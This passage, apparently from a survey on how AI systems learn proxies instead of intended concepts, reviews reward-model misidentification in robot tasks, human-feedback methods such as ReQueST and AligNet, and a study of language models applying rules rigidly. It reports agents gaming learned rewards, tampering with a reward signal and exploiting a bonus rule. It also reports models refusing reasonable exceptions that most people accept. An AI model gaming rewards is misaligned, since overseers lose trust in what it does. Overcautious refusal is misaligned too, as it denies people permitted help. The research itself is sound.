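Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It represents the agent by a few numbers, roughly how much the agent values each feature, and simulates how training would change them. Its predictions were accurate even for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to. If something like this worked for larger systems, developers could estimate which proxy a system is likely to have learned, then ask a person to judge cases that distinguish that proxy from the intended concept before anyone used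 the system.

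## Robot and driving tasks where the reward model learns the wrong feature

In most of the game experiments, the training reward was correct, but the agent learned something else from it. When a reward model trained on people's comparisons replaces a written reward, the error can start earlier, in the reward model.

Mistaking a correlated feature for a cause is called *causal confusion*. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in simulated robots. They call it *reward misidentification* when a learned reward has low error on held-out comparisons but produces bad behaviour once an agent optimises it.

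### Accurate predictions, poor behaviour

In Reacher, the simplest of the researchers' three main tasks, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. The researchers treated each simulator's built-in reward function as the true reward and trained an expert agent on it. They then replaced anywhere from none to all of the expert's moves with random ones to get runs of varying quality, and used the true reward to pick the better run in each pair. No people took part, so the preferences were perfectly consistent. The largest dataset contained all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 runs.

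The reward model then learned from the comparisons alone, and an agent trained for a million steps on its score.

| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success, agent trained on learned reward | Success, agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The gap arises because the learned reward models gave high scores to the wrong behaviour, not because the agents optimised them poorly. In all three tasks, the learned model gave the failing agent trained on it a higher score than the agent trained on the true reward (45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher).

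The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the mouth and then past it, behind the person's head. The reward model had learned to reward moving the spoon forward rather than closer to the mouth, because most training runs approached the mouth from the front, where moving forward also brings the spoon closer. The scratching robot kept its tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in circles.

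More data raised success on the feeding task from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with the full set, but it barely helped with the other two tasks. Tien and colleagues also tried a running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received directly as an input. With the two larger datasets, the learned reward was roughly correct. The problem seems to be mildest when the intended concept is a single number the model already receives as an input.

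### How a small error becomes the whole goal

A small example with invented numbers shows how a model can be right about 96% of comparisons and still reward spinning. Let $c$ be how close an arm's tip gets to the target, from 0 to 1, and let $v$ be how fast the arm turns. Raters care only about $c$. In the recorded runs $v$ also lies between 0 and 1, and it happens to be slightly higher in the good ones. Suppose the reward model ends up with

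$$\hat r = 4c + 0.5v.$$

The causal feature counts eight times as much as the correlated one, so the error looks minor. A good run ($c = 0.9$, $v = 0.6$) scores 3.9 and a bad one ($c = 0.3$, $v = 0.4$) scores 1.4, so the model gives the good run a 92% chance of being preferred. Speed can shift a score by at most half a point in these runs, so it can reverse the order of two runs only if they differ by less than 0.125 in closeness. If both features were spread evenly and independently over the held-out runs, the model would misrank about 4% of pairs, and fewer if the features were positively correlated.

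An agent then optimises this score. A perfect reach that ends at rest earns 4 points. An arm that ignores the target and spins at speed 20 earns 10, and any speed above 8 earns more than a perfect reach. No run in the data came close to such speeds, so the comparisons never tested the model's predictions there. Optimisation drives the agent to these speeds because they score highest.

A held-out test set can't be used to detect that a reward model has learned the wrong feature, because it comes from the same kind of runs as the training set. Tien and colleagues found that reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy sometimes led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

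### Irrelevant inputs, noisy choices and missing information

Tien and colleagues then varied the set-up to see what makes misidentification worse.

The reward models received distractor features, which are inputs that the true reward doesn't use, such as joint angles and the arm's turning speed. In Reacher, performance fell almost linearly as the number of these inputs increased, and removing them all improved it drastically. Removing them didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward does use. Choosing the right inputs therefore solves only part of the problem. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a pole-balancing experiment in which a policy that received only the causal inputs avoided shortcuts that failed at test time. The same limit applies there, because the policy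 can still use a causal input in the wrong way. Somebody also has to know which inputs are causal.

Itch scratching was harder still, and the reward model failed even with no distractors, perfect preferences and all the necessary measurements. A proper scratch combines contact, movement since the last contact and limited force. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a single input recording whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that without this input, the network learns simple correlations that hold throughout a run.

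To test the effect of noise, the researchers simulated four imperfect raters: one who chose randomly with Bradley-Terry probabilities, one who gave later moments more weight, one who skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and one who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Held-out accuracy stayed high while the agents' performance fell sharply. The first rater mislabelled less than 3% of pairs, yet larger datasets from this rater appeared to make results worse. One plausible reason is that such a rater errs mostly on close pairs, which determine the small weights.

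In the feeding task, they also measured how far the learned rewards were from the true one. On the states in the comparisons, the reward learned from noisy choices was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect choices (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165). On the states the agents visited during reinforcement learning, it was farther away (0.164 against 0.130).

**Partial observation.** When the reward model for feeding had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had full information. (The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, so results evidently vary between set-ups.) An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the policy didn't need that information. The reward model needed it because it was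 trained to predict choices that depended on spilled food.

Two attempts to fix the problem failed. The researchers used a separate network to detect states unlike those in the comparisons and penalised the agent for visiting them, but the agent learned to exploit that network too. They also tried 50 rounds of new feedback. In each round, the simulated rater compared ten new runs from the current agent with the old runs and with one another, and then training continued. The agent still performed poorly. This is hard to reconcile with the simple account above, in which one comparison between spinning and reaching should be enough to correct the error. Perhaps each correction left another error for the agent to find, or the old comparisons outweighed the new ones. Tien and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

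### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

Waiting for an agent to misbehave before asking about it is also dangerous on a real robot or in a car. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed to synthesise the behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST, has three steps:

1. Software learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour. It covers likely starting states and the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state.
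2. The software uses this model to construct hypothetical runs. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and several reward models train on the labels. This repeats until the person is satisfied.
3. The agent acts by planning: it simulates possible action sequences, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the beginning and plans again.

The software chooses a hypothetical run $\tau$ by maximising

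$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how useful a label would be, $p(\tau)$ is the run's likelihood under the learned model of the environment, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the run must be. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of $J$.

| What the software searches for | Why a label would help |
|---|---|
| Runs on which the reward models disagree most | The answer is likely to change the predictions |
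| Runs with the highest predicted reward | Some may be bad behaviour that the model overrates |
| Runs with the lowest predicted reward | They add unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary data |
| Runs least like those already labelled | They widen coverage while estimates of uncertainty are still poor |

The search for behavior with high predicted reward is the most relevant to a spinning arm, because it would find the spinning even if all the reward models had learned the same proxy and so agreed. A person could then mark the spinning as worthless.

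Something similar happened in a navigation task in Leike and Reddy (2019), *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, where an agent had to reach a goal area in a square that also contained a trap. In training it started in the lower left corner, near the goal, and in the test it started in the upper right, near the trap. From the initial demonstrations, the reward model extrapolated that moving up and to the right remained good beyond the goal. The first high-reward queries were therefore in the upper right corner, where the simulated user labelled them neutral, and later queries included the trap. The finished model classified every unsafe state correctly. Methods that asked only about behaviour in the training environment never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The ReQueST agent never entered the trap, but a chart in the paper shows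 that it succeeded in only about 60% to 80% of attempts.

The navigation test was also very favourable to the method. The researchers wrote the dynamics model by hand, and each query was a single jump from the start to any point in the square, whether or not the agent could reach it in one move. They set $\lambda$ to zero to allow this, and expected the method to fail if queries had to be feasible.

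Car Racing, a video game in which the agent sees a track from above, needed the opposite setting. Unconstrained queries were incomprehensible, and the best results came from runs that were possible under the dynamics model. ReQueST drove better than the alternatives, mostly because the alternatives rarely produced examples of leaving the road. The starting conditions were the same in training and test, so this isn't evidence of transfer. Leaving out the search for low predicted reward hurt performance most.

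The two tasks suggest that stranger hypothetical runs are more likely to separate the intended concept from a proxy, but the dynamics model is less reliable on them and they are harder to judge. ReQueST also did no better than the simpler methods, and sometimes did worse, when it was evaluated in the original training environments.

### The same method with human raters

Reddy and colleagues used the true reward to simulate their users. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used contractors instead of simulated users in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent had a first-person view of an arena and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version of the task, it could fall off the edge of the arena.

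Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arenas while trying to stay safe, and their recordings trained the dynamics model. One contractor then spent ten hours giving feedback by drawing a curve under each short video rather than choosing labels. The curve was high when the agent was close to an apple and at its minimum when the agent was near the edge. The first 500 videos came from random actions, and the other 200 showed what the reward model scored highest and lowest.

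The resulting agent ate two apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved randomly. A standard agent trained on the true reward ate all three but fell more than 900 times while learning, even in the best case. ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the remaining ones were the contractors' own mistakes. When the researchers removed every recording of a fall and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe as before. It could evidently learn to avoid the edge from warnings about getting near it.

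Another version tested reward tampering. The distance between two red blocks in the arena determined a standard agent's reward. That agent pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high level for the rest of the episode, and barely did the task. The ReQueST agent got its reward from the learned model, and the contractor had marked being near the blocks as bad. It was the only agent that could collect apples in these arenas, although it still touched the blocks.

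The remaining failures came partly from the simulated video, in which apples shimmered in and out of view, and partly from a rule the researchers had written. The curves rewarded being near an apple, so the best strategy would have been to stand beside one. To encourage eating, the rule added 100 points whenever the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and soon afterwards dropped to 0.1 or less, as it would when an apple disappeared. The agent sometimes triggered this bonus without eating the apple, by walking up to it, turning sharply away, looking back and repeating the sequence.

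Rahtz and colleagues found, as Tien and colleagues had, that a reward model's error on held-out feedback poorly predicted how the agent would behave. They instead chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena, which they acknowledge wouldn't be possible in a real-world application. Relying on these runs weakens the claim that the method can establish safety before deployment. The experiment also didn't test transfer to a different kind of arena.

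The method assumes that people can recognise danger and, to some extent, that there are states just short of danger. The second assumption fails for a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, which goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its grip. Some environments are also hard for people to explore safely to supply the data. Twenty contractors can wander around an arena, but few people can fly a helicopter through aerobatics.

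### When only recorded behaviour is available

Sometimes there is no usable dynamics model, and comparisons can only use a fixed set of recorded runs. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small grid-world tasks for this case. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. On a run that goes straight to the goal and stops, still water coincides with success, so a reward model may learn to reward standing still. In the other three, a misleading position or colour accompanies the goal about 90% of the time in training but not in the test.

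The IMPEC algorithm keeps a ranked list of the runs it has asked about. It picks the unranked run whose place in the list would be most informative about the reward model, then finds that place through a few comparisons. With 64 runs already ranked, about six comparisons are enough to place a new one and establish how it ranks against all 64.

IMPEC had the highest average score in five of the six tasks. It averaged 17.7 in the task where the agent had to cross a row of lava, against 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. The difference arose mostly because the other methods learned the misleading goal in more of the five repetitions. But five repetitions are few, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Every method did badly in one task, which involved finding the right door.

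The ranking makes good use of consistent answers, but one wrong answer can misplace a run relative to many others. Chen and colleagues kept the noise low, which they name as a limitation. IMPEC also can't supply a missing case, such as a run in which the water is still somewhere other than at the goal.

### Using the rater's reasons

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a sentence to each comparison giving the reason for the preference. In their main test, a simulated robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always has the same colour in training, and the test swaps the colours. Choosing a large red cube over a small blue one could reflect a preference for either size or colour, but adding "the cube is larger" identifies size as the reason.

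Their method, ReCouPLe, represents a run as a list of numbers $\phi$ and the task description as another list $\theta$, and takes their product $\phi^\top\theta$ as the reward. A language model turns the reason into a third list $\psi$. The method then splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of $\psi$ and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

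Training pushes the first part to account for the rater's choice. In the stricter of two variants, it also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both runs, so that colour can't explain the preference through the remainder. The results below are for the stricter variant, averaged across tasks, on comparisons with the colours swapped.

| Input to the reward model | Comparisons only | Reasons as an extra prediction target | ReCouPLe |
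|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements, two tasks | 71.0% | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| Measurements, four tasks | 86.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| Images, two tasks | 42.0% | 55.2% | 84.7% |
| Images, four tasks | 70.5% | 88.9% | 98.5% |

With images from two tasks, the ordinary model did worse than guessing, as one would expect if it often followed colour. Just adding the reasons as something else to predict helped much less than ReCouPLe in three of the four settings, so it matters how training uses them. With measurements from four tasks, however, the reasons added almost nothing. Reasons for a quarter of the comparisons gave much of the benefit. On the picking task with measurements, accuracy was 78%, compared with 82% when every comparison had a reason and 54% for a model trained on that task without reasons.

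It is less clear that a reason is enough when the training data contains no variation. The language model receives no information about the cubes, so its representation of "larger" does not by itself link the word to size. In all the colour experiments, the same sentence accompanies a red cube in some tasks and a blue one in others, and this variation probably creates the link. If the larger cube had been red in every task, the direction for "larger" could have come to represent redness.

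Hwang and colleagues also generated the preferences and reasons automatically, and tested their method only in simulation. They acknowledge that reasons from real people may be noisy or costly to obtain. A person who sincerely gives the wrong reason would direct the training towards the wrong feature.

*GIFT* (2026) aims to adapt a robot's learned reward to unfamiliar situations without retraining, by interpreting those situations in terms of the person's high-level intent. This could avoid the need to ask people more questions, if the system has the intent right. If it has to infer the intent from the original examples, it still has to determine whether the person wanted the large cube or the red one.

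## Image models retrained on human similarity judgements

When training data doesn't show whether a person wanted the large cube or the red one, a robot's inductive bias determines which it learns to pick. That bias depends partly on which features its network already represents well. Human judgements could change those features before anyone teaches the robot a particular task.

The most direct test of this idea is *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, in which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues retrained image models on similarity judgements.

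### A lizard among the plants

A vision model turns each image into a long list of numbers, its *representation*, which works like a position on a map, with images the model treats as alike close together. Muttenthaler and colleagues examined a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and found lizards close to some plants and fruits that had a similar texture, colour or background. The classifier could still tell its categories apart well, which was all its training required. The training did not favour placing lizards nearer to dogs than to leaves.

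The problem appears when someone reuses the representation for a new task. Suppose a developer supplies one photograph of a lizard labelled "animal". The label fits the intended concept, but it also fits a proxy such as "mottled green things", which is probably easier to learn from this representation.

The researchers measured the mismatch with a standard task from cognitive science, in which a person sees three images and picks the one that differs most from the other two. They count a model's pick as the image outside the pair with the most similar representations. With a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and models reliably pick the cake. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives a harder example, with a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, because they respond more to background colour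 and texture. This triplet distinguishes "the same kind of thing" from "the same kind of picture", and raters can answer it without naming either concept.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger ImageNet models were more accurate but not consistently closer to human similarity judgements. In the 2025 study, the smallest of the three ImageNet classifiers matched people's choices 39.3% of the time and the largest 34.8%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

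### From human choices to synthetic labels

The human data came from THINGS, a public dataset of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. The choices cover only 1,854 images, one for each kind of object. When the researchers retrained models directly on THINGS, the models almost always became worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example. Lampinen and Greff explain that the models overfit to the small set of images and forgot many of their earlier skills. The researchers therefore used the human choices to build a *teacher model*, which they used to label far more images.

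The teacher was SigLIP-So400m, a large model trained on images and their captions. The researchers left its parameters unchanged and fitted an adjustment on top, which turns each representation $x$ into

$$x' = Wx + b.$$

The similarity of images $i$ and $j$ is then $S_{ij} = x_i' \cdot x_j'$, and the probability that $i$ and $j$ are the most similar pair of three is

$$P(\{i,j\}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

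Similarities of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

Each person in THINGS made a single choice, which doesn't show how close the decision was. The researchers used a separate statistical model to estimate how likely people were to choose each option, then fitted $W$ and $b$ to those probabilities so that the teacher would be split almost evenly when people would be. A penalty preserved the finer distinctions SigLIP had already learned by keeping $W$ close to a matrix that only rescales the representation. Some constraint of this kind seems necessary. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) notes that naive transformations towards human judgements degrade performance on other tasks.

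The adjustment raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.24% to 61.7%. The highest achievable agreement is about 66.67%, because people don't always agree with one another.

Next, the software clustered the ImageNet photographs by the teacher's representations. It drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each triplet rather than human judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues call the resulting dataset AligNet.

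Finally, they retrained other models, the *students*, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for large changes to their original parameters. Some students had first learned by classifying images, others by writing captions, by matching images to text, or from images alone.

Students trained on randomly drawn triplets did consistently and substantially worse. The number of images mattered much less, and students kept most of the benefit when it was cut by up to a factor of 100. So the small number of images in THINGS may not be the only reason that direct training failed. The researchers suggest that its random triplets and all-or-nothing choices may also have contributed.

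### Agreement with people, and with the majority

To test the students on new judgements, the researchers collected a dataset called Levels from 473 people. Levels also uses ImageNet photographs, but it separates three kinds of triplet. Five people judged each triplet.

| Images in the triplet | Agreement between people | Original models | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 61.92% | 35.45–57.38% | 65.70–68.60% |
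| All from one category | 65.92% | 40.75–62.92% | 58.93–62.92% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89.21% | 70.37–93.67% | 93.09–94.24% |

The gain was largest for broad categories, the level at which the model had misplaced the lizard. After retraining, the lizard's representation was close to those of other animals and farther from those of plants. Images from the same broad category tended to move closer together, and images from different ones moved apart.

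In two rows of the table, the retrained models agree with people more than people agree with each other. This can happen because the models are compared with the majority choice. Suppose 60% of people would choose one image and 40% another, and a model always picks the more popular one. That image would be the majority choice in about 68% of panels of five, so the model would score 68%. To measure agreement between people, the researchers compared each person with the majority of the other four. A person would match that majority only about 53% of the time, counting half of the ties as matches. The model scores higher because its answers don't vary as individual people's do, and it can do so without understanding the images any better than they do. A high score also means that the model reproduces the majority's view, regardless of how the other people judged the images.

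The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. For triplets from broadly different categories, the original models' uncertainty had almost no relation to how long people took to decide. After retraining, the correlation was roughly 0.4 to 0.5. This could be useful for deciding when a system should ask for help, since the CoinRun agent's uncertainty prompted it to ask too late, but nobody in this study tested that.

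Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025 that processes text and images, matched the majority on 61.3% of the broad-category triplets without such retraining, more than any of the original vision models did. Training on language evidently supplies some of the same structure, and newer models may have more of it.

### Better performance on unfamiliar images

Agreement with people is of limited use if it doesn't help a model generalise. The researchers tested whether it does by freezing each model and training a simple classifier on its representations.

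With only one labelled example per category, retraining improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. In one case, identifying breeds of pets, accuracy rose to 2.7 times its original level.

The BREEDS benchmarks come closer to testing whether a model has learned a proxy. They use different subgroups for training and testing, so a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. A proxy such as "spotted coat" would fail there. Retraining helped on all four benchmarks and for every type of model. Even a network that started from random parameters and trained only on AligNet did about as well as the other students on two of the benchmarks. But when learning ImageNet categories from one example, that network reached only about 27% accuracy, against 56% for a pretrained student of the same size. The similarity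 labels apparently convey broad categories well, but not everything a model needs to identify particular ones.

ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify but people classify more accurately. Retraining improved every model's accuracy on it, by up to 9.5 percentage points. But after retraining, the medium-sized ImageNet classifier still got only 15.2% of the photographs right, and the medium-sized SigLIP student only 37%. If these errors come from surface proxies, retraining left most of them in place.

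Retraining helped less when the difficulty wasn't conceptual. On blurred or corrupted images, and on sketches and sculptures, the average improvement was under two points, and the SigLIP models became slightly worse. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, gained little or lost accuracy across the altered ImageNet tests, although it improved on most of the one-shot and BREEDS tests. This suggests that the method may help less as the original models improve. However, larger ImageNet classifiers gained more than smaller ones, so better-resourced models don't always benefit less.

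### How much of this came from people?

The teacher was much stronger than most of the students, so they might have improved by learning from it even without human judgements. To check, the researchers repeated the procedure with the original teacher, before fitting it to THINGS.

For one-shot learning, most of the benefit remained. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that these gains are "in large part due to the teacher model and our distillation method". The human-fitted teacher was better in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, a small but statistically significant advantage. Human judgements therefore should not be credited with the whole improvement in those 32 cases.

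The evidence is indirect for the distribution-shift benchmarks. Some students outperformed the teacher on one of the BREEDS tests, and the teacher improved when the researchers retrained it on AligNet. They infer that the human contribution matters more on these benchmarks, which seems plausible, but confirming it would require the same direct comparison.

Human judgements did improve agreement with people. The medium-sized ImageNet classifier matched the majority human choice on broad categories 36% of the time before retraining, 56% after learning from the unadjusted teacher, and 68% after learning from the human-fitted one. For DINOv2, which had learned from images alone, retraining with the unadjusted teacher reduced agreement from 57% to 49%, while the human-fitted teacher raised it to 69%.

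The researchers also took 200 pairs of same-category images on which these two versions of the classifier disagreed most, and asked 49 people to rate them for similarity of content, ignoring superficial features. The version without human data separated some pairs by such features, such as whether a photograph of a golf cart was in colour. Every participant agreed more with the version trained on human-fitted labels. Its similarities had a correlation of 0.64 with people's ratings, compared with −0.12 for the other version. This is the study's best evidence that the human data itself, rather than a strong teacher, made a model rely less on superficial features.

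Retraining brought the models closer to people's ratings of similarity *within* single categories for animals and cars, but apparently made no difference for fruit, furniture or vegetables. The researchers suspected that this is because THINGS contains more animals and vehicles. If so, retraining on human judgements helps more with new images of the kinds of thing that raters saw often than with kinds they seldom saw.

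### Similarity depends on context

AligNet gives every image one fixed place on the map, but people group the same things differently for different purposes, as with the vessel that could be a cup, a bowl or a vase. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with a fixed map picks the dog as the odd one out, because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. When the context is a picture of a deer, people pick the canoe instead, because the cart, with its horse, now counts as a picture of an animal.

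Their method lets a context image $c$ change which features count. The similarity of images $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$s_{ij|c} = \tilde x_i^{\top} A_c\, \tilde x_j,$$

where $\tilde x_i$ and $\tilde x_j$ are adjusted representations and a small network computes the matrix $A_c$ from the context image. With the deer as context, $A_c$ gives more weight to features that animals share and less to those that vehicles share.

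Taking context into account improved accuracy by up to 15% over a model that ignored it. It helped both ordinary models and those already retrained on AligNet, so improving a model's fixed representation of similarity had not removed the need for context.

The size of the gain is less impressive than it looks, because of how the researchers obtained the answers. Participants saw a central image surrounded by eight others and selected the two most similar to it. The researchers then combined those two with each of the six rejected images and treated the rejected image as the odd one out, although participants never chose an odd one out themselves. The central image therefore determined the right answer, and the context-free model had no access to it, so a gain from adding that information was to be expected. Still, the experiment shows that no single arrangement of images can reproduce all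 of people's judgements.

What a system should have learned instead of a proxy may therefore depend on its task. Putting lizards near other animals is right for a system that has to recognise animals, but the original arrangement was better for finding photographs with matching colours.

### Shared concepts before shared values

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems must understand the world through the same concepts as people before the two can share values. This is one reason to collect similarity judgements even though they contain no information about what people want.

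One of their examples is a child who watches someone pour equal amounts of juice into a tall, thin glass and a short, wide one. Young children believe the taller glass contains more. An adult and a child may both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about how, because the child lacks the concept of volume. Urging the child to be fair would not help. A machine could fail in the same way. The paper also mentions an image classifier that had learned to apply the word "wolf" to snow in the background. Feedback about how to treat wolves would not help a system with that concept much, even if it learned the feedback well.

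Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in an earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023). They consider a machine that infers the reward a person is pursuing from the person's behaviour. The usual method assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture $T$ of how actions lead to outcomes, but people plan with simplified pictures. Someone who hasn't noticed a bike lane may stand in it, and an observer who assumes they know it is there might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

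Their remedy is to infer the reward $R$ together with the person's own picture of the situation, $\tilde T$, which they call a *construal*. If the person takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ at each step $t$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(R, \tilde T)\,\prod_t \pi_{R,\tilde T}(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_{R,\tilde T}(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that someone who wants $R$ and believes $\tilde T$ would take that action.

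They also give an upper limit on how much performance a machine can lose by ignoring the construal. The limit grows with the difference between $T$ and $\tilde T$, with the largest possible reward, and with $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on future rewards. The last factor is 90 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99, so the potential loss is much larger in tasks with long-term consequences. The limit doesn't indicate how large the loss usually is.

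To show that such losses can occur, the researchers simulated people walking through three small mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow one. Some obstacles contained light-blue squares, called notches, that a person could walk through but might not notice. In the hardest scenario, a person preferred pink but didn't know about the notches. She reached pink in the one maze where an ordinary route led there, and settled for yellow in the other two. The usual method inferred with confidence that she preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred that she preferred pink. The maze with the ordinary route distinguished the two preferences, because someone who preferred yellow would have gone to yellow there too.

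The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred and whether the walker knew about the notches. In the hard scenario, 70% identified the preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method and at 0.757 with the usual one. But the reported p-values match a sample of only four data points, one per scenario, so these correlations are weak evidence. The instructions also told participants that some walkers might overlook the notches and so think they couldn't reach a goal. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this explanation when it is suggested to them, but not that they would think of it themselves.

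The maze results also support a slightly different claim from the one in the title. The joint method inferred the person's concepts and values together from the same three walks, rather than learning her concepts first. If it had adopted her concepts, it would have overlooked the notches too, so it needed to represent both the real maze and her mistaken picture of it. Moving a model's representations closer to people's, as AligNet does, doesn't enable the model to represent both. The researchers had built the two possible construals into the program, and they acknowledge that real situations contain far too many features for this.

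### From similar representations to safe behaviour

AligNet seems most likely to help when a proxy relies on surface features and the intended concept is an everyday category, as with the lizard. But harmful and harmless things often belong to the same everyday category. An edible mushroom and a poisonous one are similar by almost any ordinary standard, and a system that grouped them as people do might extend "safe to eat" from one to the other. People avoid this mistake because they know about poison, and their answers to odd-one-out questions about photographs are unlikely to reflect that knowledge.

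Relying on a teacher model creates another risk. As with a reward model, a limited number of human judgements train one network, whose outputs then train others. If the teacher has learned a proxy for the intended concept, the ten million synthetic labels will reflect it. This is less dangerous than in the robot experiments, because the students learn to match the teacher's answers and aren't rewarded for finding inputs that it overrates. But if a developer used such a model to score an agent's behaviour, the agent would be rewarded for finding inputs that the model overrates.

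It isn't clear which kind of similarity to humans matters. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models on several measures of human alignment. Models that agreed with people about broad similarity tended to be easier for people to interpret, but attending to the same parts of an image as people had no significant relation to interpretability. With only six models, these correlations are uncertain, but they suggest that a model can be human-like in one respect and not in another. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) cites evidence that some models with low alignment scores do better at tasks such as image classification.

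In all their tests of generalisation, Muttenthaler and colleagues also gave a new classifier correct labels after retraining the image model. The model's improved representations helped the classifier generalise better from those labels. An agent that already pursues a proxy may have a different problem, because it may represent the intended concept without using it, like the maze-running mouse whose network tracked the cheese.

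## Language models taught when to make exceptions to a rule

A language model can also learn a proxy for a rule written in ordinary language, because the rule's wording and its purpose usually lead to the same decision. For example, a shop that takes back shirts only in their original condition presumably wants to avoid refunding people who have worn them, and a clerk who follows the wording usually serves that purpose. A model that learned to follow instructions from ordinary cases like this could have learned to follow either the wording or the purpose. The two lead to different decisions when a customer wants to return a shirt that was already torn when it arrived.

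In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) used cases like this to compare language models with people, then tried four ways to bring the models' decisions closer to people's.

### How strictly people and models apply a rule

The researchers wrote ten scenarios, each with a role, one rule and a request that breaks it, and gave each scenario six levels of severity. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than $10, and the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the level. The 303 participants, all in the United States, answered every scenario at one randomly chosen level, so about 50 people judged each of the 60 cases. They answered yes or no and explained why. The researchers put the same cases to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

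Most people (72.7%) would accept the return of the torn shirt, and 92.3% would buy the flour at one cent over the limit. People were less willing to break a rule when the violation was larger. When a pizza chain's rule limited deliveries to 10 miles, 59.6% would deliver to a customer 10.01 miles away, but only 9.4% would deliver to one 25 miles away.

The models nearly always refused, whatever the severity. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 cases. They also refused significantly less often than Anthropic's Claude models in 58 cases, Meta's Llama models in 55 and Google's Gemini models in 48. OpenAI's o1 turned down the torn shirt because it was "not being presented in its original condition". These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more flexible.

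The models probably have the concept of a rule's purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked people and models whether characters in short stories had broken a rule. For example, an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean. One visitor walks in wearing brand new shoes, and another comes in barefoot with filthy feet. The rule's wording and its purpose both affected the judgements of every model, including GPT-4o, one of the rigid OpenAI models, even in stories that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended. In a second group of models, the typical correlation between a model's ratings and people's average ratings was about 0.91.

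But judging whether someone broke a rule differs from deciding whether to allow it. A person can agree that buying the $10.01 flour breaks the friend's rule and buy it anyway. MIT's *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations* warns that reproducing human judgement requires data from the setting where that judgement is made. Labels that record whether an action broke a rule may therefore be poor training data for an agent that has to decide what to do.

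### Prompts that changed the argument but not the answer

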